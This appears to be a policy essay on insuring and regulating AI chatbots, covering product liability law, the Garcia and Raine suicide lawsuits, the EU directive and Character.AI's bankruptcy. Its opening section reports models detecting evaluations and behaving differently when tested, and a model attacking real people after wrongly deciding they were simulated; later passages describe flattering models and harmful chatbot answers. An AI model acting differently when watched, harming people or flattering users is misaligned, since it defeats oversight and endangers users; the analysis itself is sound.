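Laboratories cannot assume that the newest AI models behave the same in a test as in use, as they always could with a fuse. In 96 percent of runs in a test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reports December findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI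 systems are weakening.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, and not only whether it suspects one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found the model treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

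Insurers could charge far too little if AI agents behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent would misuse a customer's data in 5 percent of real cases, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It would misuse data in only 0.5 percent of tests, and an insurer relying on them would charge about a tenth of what it needed to. The problem is smaller for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that lacks information about a shop's refund policy will probably give the wrong answer whether or not it recognises the test.

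A failed test remains informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a security test. In reconstructions, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A failed test is therefore better grounds for refusing a certificate than a passed test is for granting one.

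Insurers could rely less on staged tests by requiring vendors to keep records of what agents do for real customers, much as cyber insurers now scan systems in use. An agent might still behave differently if it detected somebody reading the records, and customers would have to agree to share private conversations. But the records would include the updates and new uses that an annual audit misses.

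## Lawsuits over chatbots and changes to services in use

Insurers are excluding AI from coverage partly because they expect lawsuits. Since 2024, bereaved families have been suing companies that make popular chatbots. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced changes for existing users within about a day of a major suit. No court had ordered the changes, and American product law rarely requires manufacturers to fix products they have already sold.

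### What a seller owes after the sale

American product liability law is mostly about whether a product was defective at the time of sale. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised the rules for dangers that appear after the sale in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Courts often adopt a restatement's rules, although it is not a law.

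Under section 10, a seller must sometimes warn customers about a danger after the sale. The duty applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people exposed to it and can reach them with a warning they can act on. Those people must also be unlikely to know of the risk already, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) told its clients that the duty covers dangers nobody knew about at the time of sale. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement calling this a "monster duty". Some states, including Illinois, reject the duty. A warning after the sale doesn't excuse a seller whose product was already defective when sold, according to Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*.

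Section 11 covers recalls and is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller had started one voluntarily. Even then, the injured person must show that the seller handled the recall unreasonably. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, cites decisions under the laws of more than 30 states that refuse to impose a broader duty to recall. The Restatement's reasoning is that companies regularly make new models safer, and would face "incalculable costs" if every improvement required them to recall the old ones. Several courts have added that government agencies are better at weighing the costs of a recall.

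These reasons are weaker for a hosted chatbot, because its provider can correct it for every user at once without tracing them. A family suing the provider may not need to argue for a recall, because the provider supplies the service anew in every conversation, whereas a toaster's maker supplies it only once. The family can therefore argue that the service was defective when the harm occurred. It is far from settled whether American courts will treat a hosted service as a product.

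### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, including AI that people use over a network. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely.

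Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after they released the product. The directive restricts that defence when the defect consists of a missing update that the product needed to stay safe, such as a fix for a security flaw. But it doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. A company could stop updating an old product and pay compensation for any resulting injuries if it expected that to cost less.

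The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a chatbot released in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules. If the provider substantially modifies the chatbot, it counts as a new product and the directive then applies. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or raises the risk. An update that only made a chatbot safer would probably not meet that test. Providers therefore have less reason to hold back safety fixes than they do under the AI Act's exemption, where an improvement might count as a significant change.

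The directive does not impose liability for discrimination or purely financial losses, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring filter would have to rely on other laws.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had recently returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

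Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, declined to accept this at such an early stage of the case. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also kept Google in the case and dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

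Conway's distinction suits retrofitting because a company can add an age check to a service in use without first deciding everything a chatbot may say.

The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, as had families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. No appeal court decided whether Conway was right, so other judges remain free to disagree with her.

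### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. If the allegation about monitoring is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

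The parents asked for damages and for a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and regular independent audits. The order would retrofit safety requirements onto a chatbot already in use.

OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. In its answer that November, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken the terms of use, that he had been at risk before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers.

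*Raine* does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and other families have continued to sue. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Another suit that month alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule that a woman with epilepsy followed to reduce her medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

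### What changed, and when

| Date | Lawsuits, regulators and laws | Changes for existing users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds pop-ups directing users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children's safety; the Raines sue | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and plans parental controls |
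| September 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, from 25 November |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT |

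OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the teenager has an account and agrees to link it. The age estimates are meant to protect teenagers whose parents haven't set up the controls, by automatically giving them a more restricted version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

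Character.AI went further by removing its main feature for every user it identified as a minor, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The company called these "extraordinary steps" in a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

### How much the lawsuits mattered

The timing of the changes is the best evidence that the lawsuits prompted them. Character.AI announced its helpline pop-ups as Garcia's suit became public, and OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. Engineers had probably started some of this work earlier, but a lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to finish and announce it. American courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier fault, so a company can make the change without it counting as an admission.

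The lawsuits' effect on later changes is much harder to separate from that of other pressures. California's and Delaware's attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI in September 2025 because they were reviewing its plan to restructure its business. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing several lawsuits by then, but a defendant has little reason to say that lawsuits prompted a change.

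Publicity and political pressure can be enough to make a company change its chatbots without a comparable lawsuit. In August 2025 journalists revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an inquiry, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid the topics of romance, suicide and self-harm with teenagers.

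But the lawsuits produced much of that publicity. The families published parts of their children's conversations, and the attorneys general mentioned the deaths when they wrote to OpenAI. The lawsuits probably caused the first changes fairly directly, and contributed to the later, stricter ones mainly by giving regulators and legislators a reason to act.

Defenders of liability can also point to how early the first suit came. Garcia sued almost a year before California passed its law on companion chatbots and more than fourteen months before the law took effect. She did not have to wait for a legislature to define a chatbot or for an agency to hire inspectors. The prospect of damages can also influence companies that have not been sued, because their lawyers read the same complaints. But someone had to be harmed before Garcia could sue, whereas a regulator can at least try to act earlier.

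### Whether the safeguards work

In October 2025, a Washington Post columnist bypassed ChatGPT's new parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. Age estimates should make this workaround less useful, because a new account would still show signs that a teenager was using it, though perhaps only after some time.

That month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave two OpenAI models the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects. It judged 53 percent of the newer GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43 percent for the older GPT-4o. The group tested the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which lacks some of the protections in ChatGPT, and OpenAI objected that the test missed its latest changes. The result is still a reason not to assume that a newer model is safer.

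OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent.

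Character.AI's chatbots also promised users privacy that the company could not be sure of protecting. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared "just between you and me". In 2026 the company put its users' conversations up for sale. They included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

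None of these tests measures whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, researchers would need to compare users with and without a safeguard over many months, as NHTSA tried to do with Tesla's updated cars, but only the companies have the records for that.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users protested immediately. Many preferred the older model's warmth, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

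Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, which also features in several other suits against OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update after a few days because it had made the model too flattering. The warmth that users missed and the agreeableness that worried critics may have been largely the same trait. This is lock-in, although users stood to lose an attachment rather than money.

OpenAI then tried to make the old model safer while people were using it. In September 2025 it began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even when a customer had chosen GPT-4o. Some paying customers objected that they were no longer talking to the model they had picked.

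OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with two weeks' notice, about six months after its first attempt. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates how many wanted the model, because only paying customers could choose it. The company gave low use and better successors as its reasons, not safety.

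The main difference from August was that users had a more acceptable alternative, because OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and given people more control over their tone. That made GPT-4o easier to withdraw, but a replacement warm enough to satisfy devoted users might also bring back some of the danger. People petitioned against the withdrawal, but nobody could keep a private copy of GPT-4o, whereas Stable Diffusion's users could keep version 1.5 when Runway withdrew it.

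### Harms that lawsuits miss

Fire often destroyed the evidence in the aluminium wiring cases, but chatbot conversations usually survive, so a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. The jury must still decide whether those words caused a death that may have had several causes. Causation is even harder to prove when a user harms somebody else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

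Some harms can't be traced to particular victims. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would have a mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and a careless update raises the number to 11,000. The update caused 1,000 of the crises, but the chance that it caused any particular person's crisis is only about 9 percent, and American civil courts usually require more than 50 percent. If statistics were the only evidence, all 11,000 people could lose their lawsuits. A regulator could order the company to reverse the update without identifying any victims.

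Confidential settlements hide much of what a suit uncovers. Garcia's family may have obtained promises about the design of Character.AI, but outsiders cannot check whether the company made any or kept them. This also happens in social media cases. In June 2026, three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case, YouTube avoided a trial by settling confidentially with a 15-year-old who said it had damaged his mental health (CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026)).

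A company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The operational problems were probably the worst, and the company would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. According to figures from 404 Media in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

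On 2 December the company announced a buyer for its consumer platform, for more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's technology. The two sums together equal about six months of the company's recent losses, and injured users will compete with other creditors for the money. According to the court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, the chatbots could continue under a new owner, while people they have already harmed could claim only against what is left of the old company. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct.

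The sale did give regulators a chance to intervene. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data. Under the deal announced in December, which the court was due to consider on 7 and 8 December, the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the data associated with them, but it will receive the AI models. Jones had urged the court to find out first how the company built the models, because they may derive from data it had no right to use. If the company trained them on children's conversations, withholding the accounts will not remove what the models learned.
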